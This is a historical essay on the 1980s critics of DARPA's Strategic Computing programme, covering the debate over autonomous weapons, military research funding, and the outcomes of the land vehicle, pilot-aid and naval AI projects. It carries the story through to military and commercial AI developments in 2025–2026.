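Chapman's moral argument did not depend on whether the machines worked. In the second part of "Airland Battle Doctrine" he called it a "concentrated form of modern barbarism" to send people to kill or die because of a machine's decision. He wrote that machines able to kill were capable of murder but could not feel remorse or guilt. He knew of no demon in history that was "capable of murder but incapable of being punished". He thought that engineers were on the way to building one, and that the consequences might be as irreversible as those of nuclear weapons.

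The word "murder" is difficult to apply here because murder normally requires an intention, and Chapman himself said that machines would have no motive. A landmine also kills without a motive, and people blame whoever laid it. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an article published much later by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), reports a similar view among defenders of autonomous weapons, who argue that commanders will remain responsible because they will decide when and which weapons to use.

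An example shows the limits of this reply. Suppose an armed vehicle mistakes a farmer's tractor for a military truck and destroys it. If tests had shown that the vehicle confused the two once in every twenty encounters, a commander who sent it into farmland took a known risk and can be held responsible, as can an officer who shells a village. Now suppose the vehicle had passed every test, and an unusual mixture of dust and low sunlight caused the error. The commander had no reason to expect it, the programmer did not intend it, and the manufacturer met the specification. Perhaps nobody is to blame, as in some accidents with ordinary weapons. Chapman's argument is strongest in this second case, and it relies on his other claim, that war will regularly produce untested situations.

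By the Fall 1987 article, Chapman had turned to political philosophy. He wrote that if modern weapons were making war too lethal for humans to fight, people should recognise the "deep, fundamental irrationality" of how they provided for national security, and should put their best minds and most of their money into peace. He did not explain there how a country facing a larger Soviet army should act in the meantime. Supporters of the weapons could reply that, until then, generals would still have to choose between sending machines and sending young soldiers into combat.

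### A case for the United Nations and the World Court

Chapman wanted to take the debate beyond professionals and planned a public campaign. He told Beers that "killer robots" were the next crisis in scientific ethics, comparable to the development of nuclear weapons, and that the Geneva Conventions already banned them. He had consulted specialists in international law, including Telford Taylor, the chief US prosecutor at the later Nuremberg trials, and thought his case was good enough to take to the United Nations and the World Court.

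Beers does not report which rule Chapman had in mind, but it was probably the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. ICRAC's article finds that argument insufficient for a complete ban, because the law cannot require machines to be perfect when humans also make mistakes, or forbid a responsible commander from taking any risk of error. The dispute is then about how well a particular weapon works and how much risk is acceptable. This objection is serious because ICRAC itself campaigns for limits on such weapons. Chapman was too confident that existing law settled the question.

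Chapman also could not have gone to the World Court himself, because only states can bring cases there. The United States had withdrawn its general consent to the court's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it in 1984. He would have needed a friendly government, or a United Nations body willing to ask for an advisory opinion. A treaty was more promising. In April 2013, campaigners launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. Human Rights Watch (2015), which coordinated the campaign, says they modelled it on the successful campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

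### Military money in computer science

Chapman also objected to the Pentagon's share of research funding. Severo Ornstein told Communications of the ACM after Chapman's death that he and Chapman had believed too much technology served military purposes. They would have preferred the money to come through the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds basic research.

Thomborson made the detailed case in *Computers and People* in 1986, when he taught at Berkeley under the name Clark Thompson. He calculated that the NSF had paid for 69 per cent of basic research in academic computer science in 1976, but only about 31 per cent in 1985, much less than the Defense Department's share. Military projects had received half of all federal research and development money in 1976, and were to receive almost three quarters under the proposed 1986 budget. The $8 billion increase in military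 research from 1985 to 1986 was more than five times the NSF's entire budget of $1.4 billion.

He also estimated the military share of all American computer research, inside and outside universities:

1. The Defense Department spent $10.5 billion on research in electronics and computing in 1985.
2. Industry had spent $10.8 billion in 1983. With growth of 20 per cent a year, that became about $15.6 billion in 1985.
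3. The department therefore supplied about 40 per cent of the total of $26.1 billion.
4. Some of industry's own research was aimed at military customers, so "well over half" of the total had military goals.

The last step is the weakest. To reach even half, about a sixth of industry's research would have to be for the military market. Thompson called the military share of industry's research significant but gave no number. His figures for universities do not depend on that share.

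The imbalance was greater in artificial intelligence. Beers cites congressional estimates of more than $170 million in military funding for 1987, compared with about $6 million from the NSF. The MIT scholar Emma Rothschild noted that annual federal support had risen by $18.1 billion for military research since 1981, and by $0.6 billion for all other research. She asked whether it mattered that Strategic Computing was transforming academic computer science, and that Japan's comparable programme was civilian.

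Thompson gave several kinds of evidence, beyond the size of its funding, that the military steered the field. DARPA expected the number of graduate students on its projects to double in each of the next two years. Strategic Computing paid for AI and hardware but neglected ordinary software. The theorists at Berkeley had just lost 15 per cent of their NSF grant, and he took this to mean that even they must apply to the Pentagon. Sponsors now required researchers to submit papers 30, 60 or even 90 days before publication, a rule he believed the Defense Department had first enforced in Strategic Computing. In 1981 DARPA had asked universities to keep foreigners away from equipment for chip research. Caltech agreed, but Berkeley, Stanford and MIT refused.

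Thompson thought dependence on military funding made scientists reluctant to criticise programmes they expected to fall short. Beers found people who felt such pressure. Fred Weingarten of the congressional Office of Technology Assessment told him that many AI designers could no longer do long-term research because sponsors wanted short-term military applications. Pierre Blais, a Vietnam veteran who had left intelligence work, looked for an AI job that didn't involve DARPA money and found that every company that interviewed him was receiving it. These are individual reports from one region, but they are consistent with the funding figures.

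Defenders argued that DARPA had supported open, general research for decades, and the critics largely accepted this account of the past. Beers wrote that the Pentagon had earlier "signed the checks, but gave little direction", and that the rare practical product was usually no more threatening than a chess program. Thompson recalled grants that had covered everything from AI to theory. Jacky described DARPA as a "formerly benevolent sponsor of generic research" that had become "militant and politicized". Beusmans and Wieckert wrote in *Computing, research, and war* (1989) that the military had been the main supporter of AI since about 1960, but had connected it to specific objectives and products only in the 1980s.

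The disagreement was therefore about how much had changed in 1983. The critics could point to named weapons projects and strict timetables, while defenders could point to the budget, which gave more than half of the first three years' money to the general technology base. Thompson's best example, DARPA's ARPANET computer network, later weakened his case. He argued that civilians were getting too little from it because federal money had gone into a military version, and he predicted little civilian benefit from the newer programmes, but the ARPANET's technology became the basis of the internet.

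Lucy Suchman, who co-wrote the 1984 assessment, explained to Beers why researchers preferred DARPA to the NSF. An NSF applicant wrote an enormous proposal, went through strict peer review and might receive a couple of hundred thousand dollars. At DARPA, personal contacts counted for more, and an applicant needed to catch the imagination of someone in the Pentagon. She disliked this system, but it allowed one official to back an idea that a cautious committee would have rejected. To replace DARPA, the NSF would have needed a far larger budget and perhaps some of DARPA's freedom. Thompson wanted computer scientists to lobby Congress for civilian projects costing billions of dollars. However, Congress had funded Strategic Computing after Cooper promised it military machines, and neither Thompson nor Ornstein explained why it would vote as much money for civilian research.

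## What became of the projects and the warnings

The driverless vehicle is the clearest test of the critics' predictions because DARPA had set speed and distance targets for each year. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract in August 1984. It built an eight-wheeled machine about 3 metres high, with a video camera and later a laser scanner at the front. The table compares targets with results, using Leighty and Lane; *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (1985), by the vehicle's builders, Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues; Roland and Shiman; and the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

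| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of road at 5 km/h, at least 75% of it by camera | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds (about 3.5 km/h), 86% by camera |
| November 1985 | 5 km of road with sharp corners at up to 10 km/h, all by camera | Passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding fixed obstacles | 4 km at 10 km/h; obstacle test put off to 1987 |
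| 1987, road | Top speed 20 km/h, average 10 km/h, avoiding obstacles | Top speed 20 km/h, average 14 km/h; passed plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |
| 1987, open country | 5 km at up to 5 km/h on a route of its own choosing | Several kilometres at 3.5–5 km/h; about 75% of runs completed |
| 1988–1990 | Up to 50 km at up to 50 km/h, with landmarks and several goals | Not attempted |

The vehicle was about a year behind schedule on roads. It roughly met the 1987 target for open country, but on an easy course. The staff chose routes without small obstacles because the vehicle could reliably detect only objects at least 60 to 90 cm high, and a person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h. DARPA said that on its first run the vehicle was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle, but the National Research Council mentions a Japanese vehicle that had followed white lines at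 up to 30 km/h in 1977.

### How the vehicle followed a road, and why it failed

In the 1985 version the software repeated four steps:

1. It used the colours in the camera image to separate road from everything else.
2. It traced the edges of the road and calculated a row of points along the centre.
3. It compared these points with the path it had worked out from earlier images, and gave the new image a confidence score.
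4. If the score was high enough, it drew a smooth curve through the points and steered along it. If not, it discarded the image and, in the May test, could steer by a stored map.

According to Lowrie and colleagues, the vision software gave each point a confidence rating from 0 to 100. To calculate the score, the navigation software multiplied this rating by the point's distance in metres from the old path and divided by 140, which gave an error between 0 and 1. It then subtracted the average error from 1, multiplied the result by the average rating, and rejected any image that scored below 50. For example, if every point has a rating of 90 and lies 0.35 m from the old path, the error is 0.225 and the score is about 70, so the vehicle uses the image. At 0.7 m, the error is 0.45 and the score is 49.5, so the software rejects it.

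This check only measured agreement with earlier images. It would catch a sudden mistake, but it could miss a false edge that a long shadow beside the road produced in image after image. Errors were more dangerous at higher speeds because the computer needed 1.75 seconds for each image, during which a vehicle travelling at 10 km/h covers almost 5 metres.

The system worked differently from day to day. Roland and Shiman report that dirt tracked onto the tarmac by trucks confused it, as did shadows, patches of new asphalt and, in autumn, low sunlight glittering on polished pebbles. The University of Maryland supplied a series of road-following programs. The first sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The second assumed flat ground, the third could not handle curves, and the fourth was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

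CPSR's 1984 assessment had emphasised common sense, but the vehicle usually failed at the earlier step of seeing. Still, much as the critics had described, each unforeseen condition needed another piece of hand-written software. The engineers met these surprises on a single test track that they could drive as often as they liked. The builders had also expected difficulty. In 1985 they wrote that the first two tests had needed no major breakthrough, but that the 1986 and 1987 tests would require large advances in vision and computing.

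DARPA's schedule also left Martin Marietta little time for the university research that the vehicle was meant to try out. The company ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. One subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked on the test road but not in a car park. Dan Shapiro, who worked on the project, recalls in *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project* (2008) that one manager told him to make his route planner "more AI-like" while another wanted more engineering. People at DARPA were having the same argument, which the engineers won.

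On 6 November 1987, the day after a successful demonstration, DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the yearly targets and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers wanted to use it. The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the test bed alone would cost another $3–4 million a year. The Army, the intended customer, had no requirement for a robotic vehicle, and one officer complained that DARPA's was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

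Jon Jacky, who had written about the programme in Chapman's book, gave a harsher account in an online post, *AI and military needs (robotic vehicle)* (1989). He wrote that the vehicle ran off the road at the first demonstration to which DARPA invited the press. He had read this in an article he did not identify. Roland and Shiman describe a press showing in the summer of 1986, held because the June test had gone so well, and mention no accident there. They do say that a new camera mount had made the vehicle swerve off the road earlier that year, so Jacky's story is plausible but unconfirmed.

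Jacky had better evidence for another criticism, that researchers outside the ALV project were doing better work on robotic vehicles for less money. He heard Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, say this at an AI conference in Seattle in July 1987. The National Research Council's history supports Brooks on the quality of the work. At about this time a German university team reached 100 km/h on the autobahn, although its vehicle could not detect obstacles. A month after the conference, the ALV made its first cross-country run, using software from Hughes Research Laboratories that reacted quickly to the vehicle's sensors. Brooks's work on simple, insect-like robots had influenced the software's design.

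### The Pilot's Associate and the naval systems

In 1986 DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million to develop the Pilot's Associate. Both companies paid half of the costs themselves, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. The design combined five expert systems, for mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot.

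The Good Science Project's history of the three applications describes Lockheed's first test, in March 1988. In a simulated flight, the program dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan, advised the pilot on how to evade an attack and released flares. It ran six times too slowly, taking 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. Faster machines were on the way, and the Air Force was pleased enough to hope for a system that could fly in aircraft within three years. After a second successful test in November 1989, the Air Force moved the project into further development.

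The project stalled around 1991 because of problems that faster computers could not solve. The expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers reduced the conflicts by adding software to infer what the pilot was trying to do, but they could not get the program to recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where the aircraft would end up. DARPA's 1983 plan had opened by describing a radar that failed when enemy aircraft manoeuvred unexpectedly, and eight years later its intelligent replacement had trouble with the same problem. The Air Force never put the system into service, so nobody learned whether busy pilots would accept its advice without checking it.

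The Navy benefited more. From 1986 DARPA's contractors tested their software at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, on the same data the staff used. One expert system monitored the readiness of ships and helped assign them to tasks. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff about 15 hours. A second system, which assessed what forces an operation would need, was also in full use by the late 1980s. The Navy then made the project part of a larger command system.

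A separate program went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. Officers found it useful, but it could not keep up with events. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they had to build it with invented data and leave the Navy to add the real data.

These results contradict any prediction that expert systems would be useless in war, but they fit Chapman's narrower point that AI succeeded where the variables stayed within a well-understood range. A fleet's commanders know how many ships they have and which need repair. In its 1983 plan, DARPA had also promised to rank the enemy's likely intentions, the function CPSR had most reason to fear, but neither of the Navy's two working systems did this.

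### Autonomous weapons and nuclear planning

In the summer of 1986 DARPA hired seven teams of defence contractors to work on "smart weapons", including a bomb that guided itself and a pilotless aircraft that would bomb targets in enemy territory. Roland and Shiman comment that CPSR had said the land vehicle would lead to just this kind of work, but they also conclude that Strategic Computing never produced the autonomous weapons CPSR had feared.

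By March 1990 the programme included an experiment in planning nuclear war. The goal was to cut the time for revising the American war plan from 18 months to three days, and the time for assigning new targets to weapons from eight hours to three minutes, even during an enemy attack. The experiment concerned planning rather than a computer's decision to launch, but it brought the programme much closer to CPSR's nuclear scenario than the original naval project had.

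Critics' suspicion that DARPA was secretly helping to pay for SDI is less well supported. After the budget cuts of 1986, the SDI office instead paid DARPA to continue some of its computer research, with $15.2 million in 1987 and a planned total of $209.2 million by 1992.

### Budget cuts and a quiet end

Congressional cuts and a deficit-reduction law reduced the computing office's budget by almost a third in 1986. The cuts aimed specifically at AI came after Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the office in late 1987. Schwartz thought machine intelligence was possible but that existing methods would not achieve it, and compared the effort to rowing to the moon. Annual spending on AI and robotics, including DARPA's basic research, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million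 by 1990.

This was a milder version of the collapse that Drew McDermott had asked his colleagues to imagine in 1984. Schwartz's reason for the cuts was similar to Chandrasekaran's complaint at the same meeting that researchers were offering more of the same when they needed new ideas. But Ronald Ohlander was also partly right when he predicted that the government would tolerate many failures if there were some successes. Schwartz increased funding for speech recognition and for Carnegie Mellon's driverless vehicle, and his successors restored some of what he had cut.

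Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, after spending just over $1 billion. As Roland and Shiman put it, "Only the accountants noticed." By then DARPA had shifted its focus to high-performance computing for scientific problems, and Congress never asked what had become of the intelligent machines.

### Parallel computers, Navlab and DART

The strongest evidence in the programme's favour is in parallel computing. When the programme began, many engineers doubted that machines with hundreds or thousands of processors would ever be practical. DARPA paid for prototypes and supplied them to researchers. In May 1991 one of them, built by Intel, reached 8.6 billion calculations a second, then a record. These computers were hard to program and suited some problems much better than others, but they established a design that supercomputers still use. Speech recognition also met its targets. By 1989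 a Carnegie Mellon system recognised 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy.

Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Navlab, was a converted van with room for computers and graduate students. The university had proposed to build the first two for less than $1.2 million, but DARPA paid for only one. Because the researchers did not have to give yearly demonstrations, they could run it slowly and try ideas that might fail. In 1988 the student Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a program that learned to steer by watching a person drive. It used a neural network, software that adjusts many numerical connections until its output matches the examples, and learned which features mattered without being programmed to look for edges or colours. According to the National Research Council, ALVINN raised road speeds from about 20 km/h to over 80 km/h by 1991. In 1995 a successor steered a Navlab vehicle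 for 98 per cent of a journey from Washington to San Diego.

ALVINN supports both sides. It grew out of research that Strategic Computing had funded, but it used a neural network, a technique the programme had largely dismissed. It confirms the critics' doubts about hand-written rules but weakens their broader claim about computers, because it acquired knowledge that no programmer had written down.

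The other success was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped officers plan the movement of troops and equipment. Working out which ships and aircraft were available, how to load them and where delays would occur could take weeks by hand. DART did it in hours and could produce several alternative plans. Contractors built a prototype in about eight weeks, and the armed forces used it in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 to help move an Army corps there from Europe.

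People have made very large claims for DART's savings. Roland and Shiman write that it "is said to have" justified everything Strategic Computing spent on AI, but they don't say who calculated this or how much DART saved. A larger claim is that by 1995 DART had repaid 30 years of DARPA's spending on AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* attributes this claim to DARPA, which had an interest in the answer because it had paid for the research. At the spending levels of the late 1980s, even ten years of AI research would have cost several hundred million dollars. DART was clearly useful, but a claim of savings that large needs financial records to support it.

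### The same capabilities in 2025 and 2026

Much of what DARPA wanted from the land vehicle now exists on city streets. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The researchers work for Waymo, but their study compares people and machines, which CPSR's assessment did not do. A city is still an easier place to drive than a battlefield, because nobody is trying to deceive the cars and they have detailed maps and millions of miles of ordinary practice.

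AI has also gone beyond the advice that the Pilot's Associate offered. Saab (2025) reported in *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* that an AI system from the German company Helsing had flown a Gripen E fighter in practice combat at long range. The software manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. The pilot still had to decide whether to fire, so Chapman's question about a busy person checking a machine remains open.

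The closest match to the critics' fears is in targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-supported system from Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Several teams can work at once and prepare targets in advance, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each decision. But human approval may provide little protection if this pace leaves the people giving it no time to look elsewhere for information.

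One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir denies there is any evidence of a fault in its software.

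The officials' account and Palantir's denial could both be true. If a database still lists a building as military after it has become a school, a program can work as designed and still recommend it as a target. Officers without AI could make the same error from an old map, but a faster system sends a commander more such entries each day and leaves less time to question each one. If the reports are right, Minab supports Chapman's warning about dependence on complex systems more than his warning about machines that kill on their own.

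Chapman's argument about responsibility applies only in part. People who ignored a warning took a risk they could have known about, so investigators could hold them to account, but it is harder to establish who did what. Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The Next Web (June 2026), in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, reports that Dario Amodei, the company's head, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

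### From military to private money

Companies and their investors, not DARPA, now pay for most of the leading AI research. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Strategic Computing spent about $1 billion in ten years. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and much of Anthropic's spending serves customers, but even so, the Pentagon no longer has the financial hold on the field that Chapman and Clark Thompson objected to.

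The armed forces remain an important customer for AI, and the argument is now about the terms of sale. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.
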